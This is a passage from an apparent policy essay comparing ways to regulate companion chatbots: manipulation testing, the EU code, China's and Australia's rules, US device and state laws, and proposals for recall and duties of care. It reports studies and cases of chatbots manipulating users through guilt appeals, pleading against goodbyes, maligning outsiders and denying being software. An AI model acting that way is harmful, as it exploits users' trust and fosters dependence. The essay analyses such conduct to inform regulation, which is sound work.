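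The model used at least one of the tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% without that instruction. In the policy studies, both versions of the model changed beliefs more than the cards did and got more people to sign petitions, but neither did significantly better than the other.

The model had its largest effects in finance, where people who chatted with either version were more likely than card readers to switch sides and to stake money. Its effects were weakest in health, where the manipulative version got more people to switch sides, but the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening views people already leaned towards. Participants in India responded differently from those in Britain and the United States in most comparisons.

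Akbulut and colleagues had ethical and practical reasons to measure both efficacy and propensity. They argue that manipulation wrongs people by bypassing their judgement even when it fails, and that it may do further damage when it succeeds. Developers can also observe a model's behaviour before release far more easily than its effects on people. Counting manipulative tactics could have replaced trials with thousands of participants if the tactics had reliably predicted success, but they did not. In exploratory analyses, appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in people's beliefs and actions, while maligning outsiders correlated with more change in beliefs.

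The study weakens the objection that nobody can test for persuasion before release. However, its results depended so much on the subject and the country that one score could not reliably place a model in a tier. A companion tier would need its own trials. The researchers did not test companionship, romance or mental health, which they list as contexts for further work, and their participants had a single text conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. A guilt appeal that puts someone off in a policy argument might work very differently coming from a companion they have confided in for a year.

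Even the 8.8% figure doesn't measure how often these tactics appear in ordinary use, which matters most for companions, because the model still had a hidden goal. The rate in ordinary use may be higher or lower. King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to study conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, and will extend the research to audio, video and images. Audio tests would be closer to the voice calls that companion apps sell.

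### Manipulation in the EU code

Providers of the most advanced models can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to comply with the AI Act. The code's chapter on safety and security, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires every signatory to assess four risks: CBRN attacks or accidents, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large numbers of people or those who make especially important decisions. The means can be persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, particularly over many turns of conversation.

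A signatory must work out scenarios in which its model could enable such manipulation, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It must also define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards or restrict or withhold the model, and then assess it again. A signatory may use different criteria where tiers are unsuitable, but only for systemic risks other than the four named ones. OpenAI's compliance document of May 2026 sets no tiers for manipulation, which is hard to reconcile with the code unless OpenAI has defined them elsewhere.

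Whether this covers companions depends on the words "strategic" and "targeting". A company that trained its chatbot to make millions of users feel guilty about leaving would arguably be distorting their behaviour strategically, but that is harder to say of a company whose chatbot became clingy by accident.

The code also requires signatories to look for systemic risks beyond the four it names, drawing on examples that include "public mental health". It lists the number of people using a model and a tendency to manipulate as possible sources of risk. So a signatory could hardly leave dependence off its first list without considering it. But the AI Act still requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, so the signatory could then remove dependence if much weaker models cause it just as readily. If it kept dependence on the list, it could assess the risk using criteria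 other than capability tiers, and those would suit the problem better.

Incident reporting avoids part of this difficulty because it starts from harm that has already occurred. Signatories must report a death within 10 days of learning that their model was involved in causing it, directly or indirectly, and serious harm to a person's mental health within 15 days. They must also monitor their models after release. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the Commission's AI Office discussed in July 2026 how information on real-world use could support that monitoring. For harms that take months to appear, such information may be more useful than another test before launch.

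### A sketch of a relational tier

Neither Google nor the EU has designed a tier for dependence, but their rules contain some of the parts for one. The threshold would have to combine propensity with exposure. To measure propensity, testers could run long simulated relationships with the product as customers receive it, including its persona, memory and notifications. They would count how often the chatbot disparaged a friend the simulated user mentioned, pleaded with the user not to log off, or lied when asked whether it was human. To measure exposure, they could use the provider's records of how many people used the product, for how long, and how many of them were minors.

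Multiplying the rate of guilt appeals by the number of users would not show how often each user receives them. Suppose one app responds to 30% of goodbyes with a guilt appeal and has 10,000 users, while another does so 2% of the time and has a million. If everyone says goodbye once a day, the small app makes 3,000 guilt appeals a day and the large one makes 20,000. But each user of the small app gets about nine a month, while each user of the large app gets fewer than one. Relational harm comes from repetition, so the small app may well be more dangerous for anyone who uses it. A sensible threshold would limit what a single user experiences on an app of any size and set stricter requirements for providers as their audience grows, but the evidence needed to set those limits does not exist yet.

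The safeguards would mostly be changes to the product. A provider could stop the chatbot from pleading when users say goodbye, make it admit that it is software, restrict its unprompted messages, and train it to encourage users' friendships. Above a higher threshold, the provider might have to give a new voice or memory feature to a small group and monitor those users for several months before releasing it to everyone. The EU code already lists gradual access as an example of a safety measure.

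The timing of assessments would also have to change. Google reassesses a model when its capabilities have grown enough to matter. Under a relational tier, a companion app would also need reassessment when its provider rewrote a persona, or when the app became popular with teenagers, even if the app itself had not changed.

Capability could still play a smaller part in the scheme. A model that could work out which appeal would keep a particular user engaged might deserve stricter limits even before it had used that ability, though whether relational harm grows with capability is a separate question. Supporters of a tier would mainly gain a commitment to hold back a harmful feature until its safeguards work. OpenAI's framework makes no such commitment for dependence.

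### Missing attackers and small providers

One objection is that companion apps usually have no malicious user. OpenAI's safeguards address two main routes to severe harm: a malicious user, and a misaligned model that causes harm on its own. Neither route fits Maya's case, in which the model may be behaving as its provider intended.

But a harmful instruction can also come from the company that builds a product on a model. Akbulut and colleagues gave one version of their model a prompt that only stated a goal and prohibited deception, to represent one that might look innocuous. A companion app's standing instruction to keep users engaged could look similarly innocuous. Google could extend its idea of misuse to include business customers who write such instructions, and check how those customers' products behave. The objection therefore counts more against the frameworks' current wording than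 against a relational tier.

It is harder to answer when the developer and the provider are the same company. Under a voluntary framework, the company would need to treat its own commercial aims as the threat and decide for itself when a profitable feature had become too risky. Outside testers would help only if the company had to act on what they found.

The other objection is that the tiers may miss small providers. Google's framework covers only Google's models. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU chapter assumed that its systemic risk obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, and they urged the Commission to keep the number that low as more models pass the compute threshold. The chapter also applies to model providers, and companion apps are usually built on another company's model.

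Large developers could pass some requirements on to companion app companies. Under the code, a signatory assessing its model should consider what software others may foreseeably build it into and how many people use that software. A developer that sells access to its model could require these companies to limit guilt appeals and unprompted messages, and cut off those that refused. A company that rejected the terms could switch to a model with downloadable weights and run it on its own computers, where the model's developer could not see how it was used. Google acknowledges a similar problem with its own safeguards, some of which have much less social value if other developers do not adopt them.

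A relational tier at the large laboratories could still protect the many people who use general assistants for companionship. Adam Raine was talking to ChatGPT, which a tier at OpenAI could have covered. Such a tier would not protect someone whose companion runs on a small company's modified copy of a free model.

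## The case for tiers and licences based on use, audience and reach

Another group agrees that riskier systems should face heavier rules, but would judge risk by what a product is for, who uses it and how many people it reaches. Licensing already works this way in other fields. A driver needs a further licence to carry paying passengers, even if the car is no more powerful. By the same reasoning, a language model may need little supervision when it helps an accountant with spreadsheets, but a great deal when a company gives it a name and a flirtatious manner and offers it to teenagers.

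Tiers based on use, audience and reach suit companion chatbots because they reflect who is exposed to a chatbot and how widely, which training compute does not. These criteria are also fairly easy to check, since a regulator can read an app's advertising and ask for its user numbers without testing the model. But they reveal little about how a chatbot tends to behave, so two apps with similar users would be in the same tier even if only one of them pleaded with people to stay.

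### China's rules on human-like services

China has gone furthest with this approach. On 10 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and four other government bodies issued rules for services that interact like humans. The rules took effect on 15 July and apply regardless of the model's size or power. According to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation of the full text by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, they cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research are exempt unless they involve such interaction.

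A provider must assess the safety of its service and send a report to the provincial internet regulator when:

- it launches the service or adds human-like features to an existing one;
- new technology significantly changes the service;
- the service has at least 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users;
- the service poses a risk that could affect national security or the public interest; or
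- regulators ask for an assessment.

The user thresholds are the most distinctive trigger, but the launch trigger reaches further because it covers an app that has no users yet. The thresholds then require another assessment once the app's audience has grown. A December 2025 draft, reproduced by the Chinese news site Huanqiu, had the same numbers and also covered launches. It would also have required an assessment when a service might affect the legitimate rights and interests of individuals. The final text no longer mentions individuals in that clause, and the remaining phrase, "the public interest", fits one user's dependence less well. Regulators can still demand an assessment whenever they consider it necessary.

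The scheme is similar to licensing, but providers assess themselves, and nothing in the new rules requires an official to approve the report before the service opens. Provincial regulators review the reports once a year and can order a new assessment or inspect the provider. However, Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that app stores must verify that a companion app has completed its assessment and filings before they list it. A provider that skipped the assessment could therefore have no easy way to reach customers.

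Many of the other requirements apply to providers of every size. A provider may not pander to users so much that it induces dependence and damages their real relationships, or make replacing social contact a goal of its service. It must stop promptly when a user asks to leave and may not prolong the conversation. It may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and it needs a guardian's consent to offer any other companion to a child under 14. If a user appears to be in danger of suicide, the provider must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

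Only some of these duties would have helped Maya, the student who stopped answering her sister. The provider must remind users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use, but someone who talks to a companion for forty minutes each evening never sees that reminder. She would have to rely on a separate duty to show a warning when a user seems too dependent, and the rules do not define the signs of dependence. The safety assessment must cover the number of users, their ages, how long they use the service and how the provider handles emergencies and complaints, but it does not have to establish whether users are losing touch with other people.

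### Australia's tiers for children

In Australia, the tiers depend on the risk to children. Industry associations wrote a set of online safety codes, and eSafety, the national regulator, registered the one for most stand-alone AI services on 9 September 2025. It took effect on 9 March 2026. eSafety's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025) classes a generative AI service as "high impact" if people can use it to produce certain restricted material, unless its controls make that risk immaterial. The code gives companion chatbots as an example. This is a kind of capability test, but a small, cheap model can meet it.

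The provider then rates the risk that Australian children will use the service to generate pornography, other highly explicit sexual material, self-harm material, extreme violence or instructions for violence. The provider rates each kind of material separately. High risk puts the service in Tier 1 for that material, moderate risk in Tier 2 and low risk in Tier 3. The provider must consider the service's functions, purpose and scale and, where relevant, its users' ages and how many of its monthly account holders are children. A service whose main purpose is to generate one of these kinds of material is automatically in Tier 1 for that material.

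A Tier 1 provider must check ages and control access where technically feasible and reasonably practicable. A Tier 2 provider can either do the same or prevent its chatbot from producing the material, which includes testing the model regularly and fixing any problems it finds. A Tier 3 provider doesn't have to do either. Before making a change that would significantly increase the risk, a Tier 1 provider must consider which features could reduce that risk. The penalty for breaching a direction to comply can reach A$49.5 million, according to eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*.

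These tiers respond to audience and reach much as the theory recommends, but they rate content. eSafety's *Overview of the Phase 2 Industry Codes* (2025) notes concern about chatbots that simulate personal relationships, but the measures it describes are against age-restricted material. If Maya had been 15, the code would have kept her companion from sending her explicit stories but not from telling her every night how much it had missed her.

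There is some evidence that this kind of pressure changes companies' behaviour. In October 2025, eSafety required Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI to answer questions about their safety measures, and found that none had meaningful age checks. By March 2026, Character.AI had introduced age checks in Australia and removed chat from its version for under-18s, Chub AI had withdrawn from the country, Chai had limited its companions to subscribers, and Nomi had promised further age checks. Lawsuits and bad publicity were also pushing some of these companies to make such changes, so eSafety was not solely responsible.

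### Medical devices and licensed therapists

Medical-device regulators sort products by what their makers intend them to do. The US Food and Drug Administration's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines digital mental health devices as products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. Under this test, an app that its maker sells as a treatment for depression is a device, but one sold as a friend ordinarily isn't, even if it runs on the same model and half its users are depressed.

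The summary comes from a meeting on 6 November 2025, at which the FDA asked outside advisers about generative AI for mental health. In the FDA's record of the meeting, agency official Gioia Guerrieri divides software into three groups: software that is not a device, devices that pose so little risk that the agency chooses not to enforce its requirements, and devices that need review before sale.

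A chatbot that treats depression could well belong in the last group, but the agency had little experience of judging one. A summary on the legal news site Mondaq reported at the time that the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of them for a mental health condition. The advisers therefore considered a hypothetical product, which Orrick's *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025) describes as a prescription chatbot for adults with major depressive disorder. Law360 reported that the 11 advisers sat in silence when staff asked about a version for depressed children. Their chair, Ami Bhatt, said, "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say."

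The meeting did not change the rules. The FDA briefing paper stated that it was neither draft nor final guidance, and according to TechInformed, the agency announced no new enforcement programme or class of products. As of that meeting, the United States had a category that could cover a therapy chatbot, but no therapy chatbot had passed review.

US states regulate therapy by licensing the people who practise it. Covington's *FDA to convene advisory committee meeting on genAI mental health devices* (2025) mentions Illinois among the states that have turned their attention to AI. An Illinois law of August 2025 allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but not to conduct therapeutic conversations. Nevada prohibits companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide mental health care.

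The argument for applying licensing rules to AI is that the same service should meet the same standard. A human therapist typically needs a graduate degree, supervised practice and an examination before practising independently. A licensing board can then hear complaints and suspend the therapist. It seems odd to require this of a therapist with thirty clients but not of a company whose product counsels thirty thousand people, especially since a flaw in the product could affect all of them.

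Illinois applies the principle in a way that amounts to a ban, because software cannot hold a licence. The other option is to design an equivalent licence for chatbots. A company might have to test its chatbot in a supervised trial, name a clinician who answers for it, keep conversations confidential, and accept that a board could suspend the service. An equivalent licence seems better where people would otherwise face a long waiting list, and the FDA's advisers heard about the shortage of qualified professionals. A provider can change a chatbot's temperament overnight, whereas a therapist's stays much the same from week to week. The licence would therefore have to cover a particular version, and the company would need to return to the board after any substantial update.

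Neither approach does much about ordinary companion chatbots. A provider can avoid a therapy licence by not offering therapy, and most companion apps offer friendship or romance.

### Approval and recall

*From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026), a Brookings Institution policy brief from May, tries to close this gap. The law professor Gaia Bernstein proposes that the United States regulate companions, excluding therapy apps, as it regulates drugs and medical devices. She identifies three layers of harm: companions lack guardrails against things like encouraging self-harm, their makers design them to maximise engagement, and they may stop children from developing social skills or erode the skills that adults already have. In her view, most laws deal only with the missing guardrails.

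Device law covers products based on what their makers intend them to do, so it leaves out products that affect health unintentionally. Bernstein's main legal change would be to base coverage on impact instead, which would bring in companions. This would be full licensing, since a company would have to show before launch that its companion operates within guardrails, does not foster excessive use and does not displace human relationships.

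Bernstein considers recall the more urgent power because many companions are already on the market. A regulator, which might be the FDA, the Federal Trade Commission or a new body, could order a company to withdraw a harmful companion until it had redesigned it. She expects such orders to be rare. Carmakers and device manufacturers start most recalls themselves, and she argues that they do so because the authorities could compel them. Software is also easier to recall, because a company can change or disable a feature remotely. OpenAI did much the same voluntarily when it withdrew its overly flattering update to GPT-4o.

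She would also require companies to report problems and changes in how people use their products, and she points out that they already collect this information for advertising and training. Apple and Google would have to remove non-compliant apps from their US stores, which would affect foreign providers as well.

Bernstein also wants people to see proposals to keep minors away from companion chatbots as recalls rather than bans, as legislators and advocates call them, because a company could redesign its product and bring it back. She compares this to the FDA's review of drug applications, noting that more than a third first receive a letter listing their deficiencies and that most companies that resubmit eventually succeed.

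The comparison with a car recall does not fit well when a law bars minors from any chatbot that simulates companionship. A recalled car is still a car after it is repaired, but a company could return to the market for minors only with a product that is no longer a companion. That may be the right policy for children, but "ban" is a fairly accurate word for it. The comparison works better for proposals that list particular unsafe features, because a company could remove the guilt appeals and keep the character.

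Bernstein's approval test is also very demanding. To show that a companion does not displace human relationships, a company would have to follow users for months and compare them with similar people who had not used it. It would have to do this before launch, when the product had no ordinary users. Recall avoids that problem but can distress existing users. Bernstein mentions the distress of adults whose companions changed after an update, and treats it as a reason to act before more people become attached. It is equally a reason to recall gradually, since the people most upset by a sudden withdrawal would be the ones the regulator most wanted to protect.

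### One app under every trigger

An example shows how much the choice of trigger matters. Suppose a companion app has 3 million registered users and runs on a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The provider advertises friendship and romance and makes no medical claims. The app's characters will write explicit scenes for anyone who ticks a box saying they are 18. For simplicity, assume that the provider and all its users are in a place where the rule being considered applies.

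As calculated earlier, training such a model takes about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The EU's compute threshold is about 14 times that amount, and the one in California's Senate Bill 53 is about 139 times that amount.

| Trigger | What it tests | Does it catch the app? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | No | Nothing, unless the Commission designates the model |
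| California compute threshold | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | No | Nothing |
| China, at launch | Continuing emotional interaction with the public | Yes, at any size | Safety assessment and report |
| China, by users | 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users | Yes, three times over | Further assessment and report |
| Australian code | Ability to produce restricted material, then risk to children | Yes, probably in Tier 1 for sexual material | Age checks |
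| US device law | Intention to treat or diagnose a condition | No | Nothing |
| State therapy licensing | Offer of therapy | Probably not | Nothing |
| Bernstein's proposal | Simulated companionship and its effects on health | Yes | Approval before launch, and possible recall |

Small changes to the example produce odd results under some triggers. With the same training data, a model would pass the EU threshold at about 111 billion parameters. If the provider switched to such a model and kept its characters, advertising and users, the EU's systemic-risk duties would apply, though to the model's maker. Users might notice only that the characters had become better at conversation. Under device law, the app would become a medical device if the provider added one line to its advertising saying that the app treats depression, even if the software stayed the same.

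China's triggers are steadier because they depend on the emotional relationship and the size of the audience. This is the main evidence for basing tiers on use and reach. An app with 3 million users is a significant part of the companion market, but a compute threshold gives a regulator no reason to examine it.

However, bringing the app under a scheme achieves little if the consequences are weak. China's new rules set a maximum fine of 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, where a violation harms someone's life or health and no other law sets the penalty. For this app, that would be one cent per user. The provider is much more likely to worry about the regulators' power to order it to close the service. In Australia, age checks would protect children from the explicit scenes but would not change adults' relationships with the characters. China forbids the provider to induce dependence that damages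 users' real relationships. But of the schemes in the table, only Bernstein's would require the provider to show before launch that its companion does not displace those relationships, and no government has adopted her proposal in full.

### Relabelled products

A provider can try to escape a purpose test by changing how it describes its product. For example, it can relabel an app that offered to treat loneliness as a "wellness friend" without changing the software. In *Paranoid Android*, its account of the FDA meeting, the law firm AGG expects the boundary between wellness and clinical use to influence the agency's future guidance. As long as intended use determines how an app is regulated, companies have a reason to describe their apps as wellness products and let users work out what they are good for.

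Supporters can answer that the test should be based on what the product does, as it already is under the Chinese definition. Calling a companion a productivity tool would not exempt it if it had a personality and asked every night how the user was feeling. Bernstein goes further by considering the effects on users.

Each step makes the rule harder to evade but also harder to apply. Anyone can read an advertisement on launch day, but a companion's effects may take months to appear, so an official deciding whether to approve a new one has none to examine. Function is probably the best compromise. An inspector could find out in an afternoon whether an app has a persona, remembers personal details and sends messages first, and a provider would struggle to hide these features while using them to sell the app.

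### Assistants that people use for company

A rule that identifies companion chatbots by their features has a different problem, because general assistants increasingly share those features. Australia's eSafety commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, has said that the line between assistants and companions is starting to blur. Such a rule might cover every popular chatbot, even when people are using it for help with tax returns, or it might leave out the assistants that many people confide in.

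One answer is to regulate the companion feature within a larger product. eSafety's *Schedule 4 Social Media Services Core Features Online Safety Code* (2026) requires a social media company that has a companion chatbot to assess and rate that feature, but not to treat its whole network as a companion. China's launch trigger similarly applies when an existing service adds human-like features.

Chinese companies responded to the new rules by separating their products. ByteDance told users of Doubao, the country's most popular chatbot, that it would close the feature for creating custom personas on 15 July, the day the rules took effect. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026), the notice directed them to a separate companion app. Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao issued similar notices. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to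 rein in AI companion bots* (2026) describes all three as suspending their "AI agent features".

Three large companies found the category clear enough to act on, so the objection that nobody can separate companions from assistants looks overstated. A company that moves its personas into another app makes the regulator's job easier and spares people who only want help with an essay from measures they don't need. But the separation has limits, because a student who has lost her custom character can still tell the ordinary assistant about her day, and it may reply warmly and remember what she said. Adam Raine was using a general assistant, and removing custom personas from it might not have changed his conversations.

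To cover such cases, a rule would have to consider how people use an assistant as well as which features it offers. If an assistant had 500 million monthly users and one in a thousand came mainly for emotional support, that would be 500,000 people, five times China's monthly threshold. The provider could estimate the share from a sample of conversations. A regulator might then require protections only for those conversations. But a person or software would have to read private conversations to classify them, and people who confide in a chatbot have more reason than most to object.

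### Small apps and vulnerable users

User thresholds measure how many people a provider could harm but not how easily it could harm them, so they can also miss a small app whose users are unusually vulnerable. An app that imitates dead relatives for 20,000 bereaved people would have a fiftieth of the registered users that China's threshold requires, yet many of them may be grieving, isolated and reluctant to let the character go.

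China's launch trigger would require this app to submit an assessment before it had any users. The rules also give special protection to minors and older people, but age is a crude guide to vulnerability. A 45-year-old widow may be vulnerable, yet she belongs to neither group. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, an article in Sun Yat-sen University's social science journal, Dong and Wang (2026) criticise the rules for relying on a single standard of who is vulnerable. They propose adding users' mental state as a factor and introducing an earlier risk assessment.

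Mental state would indicate who is at risk much better than age does, but providers would have to find out about it, and asking every new user about depression or bereavement would give them some of the most sensitive information a person has. A less intrusive rule could be based on the audience a provider seeks. If an app advertises to the bereaved or the lonely, the regulator can put it in a higher tier without learning anything about individual users. The provider might then advertise more vaguely, which would bring back the relabelling problem but also make it harder for the provider to find vulnerable customers.

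Small providers may need supervision more than large ones. Of the four companies eSafety questioned, Nomi and Chub AI had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation. Neither tested all the models behind its service for weaknesses or monitored all of them for harmful material. A scheme that applies only to services with at least a million users would exempt companies like these while they remained below that threshold.

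### The cost of permission

Requiring small providers to obtain approval would make the market harder to enter. If a trial acceptable to the regulator cost $2 million, an app with 3 million users would pay 67 cents per user, and the bereavement app would pay $100. Large companies can also afford lawyers who know what the regulator expects. ByteDance could send Doubao's users to a companion app it already had, while a start-up may have only one product. Some companies in China have warned that rigid rules would impede innovation, and Chub AI left Australia rather than answer to its regulator.

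Whether Chub AI's departure is a loss depends on what it was offering. eSafety called the changes at the four companies positive, given the safety gaps it had found. A company that cannot afford to check what its characters tell a suicidal user deserves little sympathy over the cost of entry. Bernstein adds that careful companies are already at a disadvantage, because a provider that makes its companion less addictive loses users to one that doesn't. A common minimum standard would remove that disadvantage.

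Her argument shows why every provider should meet some standard, but not that every provider should need prior approval. Under a graduated scheme, a new app could submit a short self-assessment, and only apps with a large or especially vulnerable audience would need full trials. China does something similar by telling providers to match their safety staff and technical measures to the service's type and size and its users' characteristics. It also encourages them to test their products in a shared government-backed environment.

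Shared testing would help small providers most where they build on the same few downloadable models. A regulator could have a popular model tested once, for example on how it responds to suicidal users, and let every small provider rely on the results. Each provider would still have to test its own characters, because a persona and a few standing instructions can make a model that did well in those tests act sulky when its user goes out.

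## The case for duties on every provider instead of tiers

Even a persona that tests well can affect two people differently. One user may chat with a character for a week and delete the app, while another confides in it for a year and comes to need it. Critics of tiers conclude that relational harm develops through a person's relationship with a product, so nobody can identify it by classifying the product beforehand. They want every provider to have a duty of care to its users from the first conversation, however small its model or audience.

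Some of these critics propose a general duty of care, under which a court or regulator would decide whether a provider had done enough. Legislators have mostly preferred lists of specific duties for any product that meets a definition. A list is easier to follow, but it covers only the harms its drafters thought of.

### Vulnerability that develops during use

The law usually protects vulnerable people by identifying them in advance. Equality law lists characteristics such as age and gender, privacy law gives children extra protection because they are still maturing, and consumer law protects people in particular situations, such as buying goods. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, argue that companion chatbots do not fit this pattern, because a user can become vulnerable through the conversations. A scheme that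 sorted users by risk during Maya's first week with her companion would have had little basis for classing her as vulnerable.

Teo and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. A chatbot that behaves as if it had needs may lead a user to look after it to her own detriment. A user whose companion always agrees with her may drift towards more extreme beliefs in what they call an "echo chamber of one", where nobody else can hear the conversation. The provider can also change or end the relationship at any time, or charge more once the user is attached.

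The EU's AI Act shows what classifying systems in advance can miss. It puts chatbots in a limited-risk category, where the main duty is to tell people they are talking to AI, which many attached users already know. The Act also bans AI that manipulates people, or exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if significant harm results or is reasonably likely. But the ban on manipulation concerns people's ability to make an informed decision, and Maya never decided to give up her sister. The Act counts harm that becomes significant as it builds up over time, but Teo and colleagues find little guidance on how to assess it.

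This is a good argument against relying only on labels that a product receives at launch. The labels still have some use, since an app that pleads with everyone to stay is riskier from the first day than one that doesn't. The argument also seems to pose a problem for a duty of care, which covers only foreseeable harm. One answer is that a provider need not foresee which user will be harmed. The owner of a swimming pool can't tell which swimmer will get into trouble, but can still be expected to hire a lifeguard.

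### An open-ended duty of care

Fraser and colleagues compared Australia's code, the first companion chatbot laws in California and New York, and OpenAI's own policies, and found three kinds of measure. "Locks and blocks" keep some people out through age checks, or stop a chatbot from producing harmful content. Relational measures respond to how a user's relationship with a chatbot is developing, for example by moving a distressed user to a less emotive model or alerting a parent. Accountability measures, such as complaint systems, annual reports and the right to sue, help outsiders learn what a provider is doing and hold it responsible for the results.

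None of the four combines all three kinds of measure well. Australia has strong locks, blocks and accountability but few relational measures. OpenAI has the most developed relational measures, including an instruction that its models respect users' real-world relationships, but outsiders cannot enforce them or see how consistently the company applies them. California and New York rely heavily on reminding users that a chatbot is not human. Fraser and colleagues think reminders are easy to provide and worth having, but not enough, because people can know that a companion is software and still respond to it emotionally.

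Even a combination of the best measures would not satisfy those who favor duties on every provider. Risk-based regulation starts from a list of risks, and a provider could manage all of them while still profiting from its users' dependence. They compare this to pollution, because the provider keeps the revenue from long conversations while users, families and public services bear the costs. They see the imbalance of power between provider and user as the underlying problem, and point out that many areas of law place extra obligations on those who benefit from other people's reliance.

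Their proposed duty would require providers to act in users' best interests as well as avoid foreseeable harm. When Maya hesitated over a classmate's dinner invitation, the chatbot replied that a quiet night in was fine, which broke no content rule. A provider acting in her interests might have trained the chatbot to encourage her to go, even though she would then have spent the evening away from the app.

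Companies would press for more precise terms, and Fraser and colleagues cite Britain as a warning. Britain first planned a broad duty of care for online platforms but ended up with fairly specific rules, and following them protects a platform from liability. Fraser and colleagues would keep specific rules for known risks and have regulators and industry update the guidance together, but compliance alone would not prove that a provider had met its duty. Their proposal leaves the detailed design to later work, so it is hard to predict how courts would apply the duty.

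### California's and New York's first companion laws

New York passed its first companion chatbot law as part of the state budget in 2025. Providers must look for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, refer users who show them to a crisis centre, and remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human (WSHU, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 243 that October (Nguyễn, 2025, *Gavin Newsom signs law to regulate AI, protect kids and teens*). It closely follows New York's law, but also requires providers to take reasonable measures to keep chatbots from producing sexually explicit content for minors, and to report each year how many users they have referred to crisis services.

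Both laws exempt some productivity tools, and a small difference in wording may determine whether they cover ChatGPT. California exempts a system that people use "only for" purposes such as productivity or technical assistance. People also use ChatGPT for other things, so Fraser and colleagues conclude that the law appears to cover it. New York exempts a system "primarily designed and marketed for" such purposes. OpenAI could argue that this describes ChatGPT, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that ChatGPT may "act like a friend". California's wording is better suited to cases like Adam Raine's, because a company cannot avoid the law by citing the purpose it designed the product for.

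Fraser and colleagues write that both laws let people who have been harmed sue for damages, but WSHU mentions only penalties that New York's attorney general would enforce. A right to sue matters because families can use it when officials do nothing, though many can't afford a long case.

Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the catastrophic-risk law with a compute threshold, two weeks before he signed SB 243. In a single session, California therefore based one law's trigger on training compute and the other's on a product's social role. New York has a similar pair of laws. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's law on the most advanced AI in December 2025. A state can evidently replace tiers with duties on every companion provider for relational harm and still keep tiers for weapons and cyberattacks.

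### Twelve state laws by September 2026

Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by 1 September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. Most cover only chatbots that have human-like features and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but five states use broader wording that covers any chatbot that simulates human conversation.

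All twelve require providers to disclose that users are talking to AI and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. All but New York and Rhode Island also added protections for minors, such as limits on sexual content, manipulative engagement and emotional dependence. Several prohibit chatbots from claiming to be mental health professionals.

The laws differ more in their details than in their principles. Washington requires providers to prevent chatbots from claiming to be human to users of any age. Oregon requires providers to use clinical expertise to decide what happens when someone continues to express suicidal thoughts after seeing crisis information. Connecticut bans providers from offering minors a companion that they could reasonably foresee "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. A small model could fail this test as easily as a large one, which is also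 true under Australia's code.

These laws help children and people in crisis most. Maya is an adult who isn't suicidal and knows that her companion is software, so most of the laws would change little for her.

### New York's ban on unsafe features

New York went much further with Senate Bill 9051B, which Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) describes it as a ban on a dozen kinds of "unsafe" feature for users under 18.

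The New York State Senate's statute, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers obvious dangers such as promoting suicide, producing sexually explicit material and encouraging a child to keep secrets from adults. It also bans much of what makes a chatbot feel like a friend. A chatbot may not suggest that it is human or has emotions, imply a personal relationship with the child, flatter the child, offer personal opinions or ask unprompted questions about the child's feelings. It also may not use personal information the child shared more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session.

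If Maya had been 16, the chatbot's greeting that it had missed her would almost certainly have broken this law. Telling her that she deserved people who listen might have counted as flattery, and approving of a quiet night in might have counted as a personal opinion. New York's approach can interrupt a harmful pattern by banning the messages that make it up, but it also bans those messages when they are harmless.

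The law covers almost any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation. A research or productivity tool is exempt only if it cannot respond on other topics, so general assistants such as ChatGPT appear to be covered. A provider must establish that a user is an adult before offering the banned features. Unless regulations provide otherwise, the provider cannot take the user's word that they are 18, so adults who do not verify their age will get the restricted version.

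The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, damages, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. If a court counted each child as one violation, a provider that gave a banned feature to 1,000 children could owe up to $25 million. The attorney general can also act when a provider is about to break the law.

### The EU's proposal on emotional dependence

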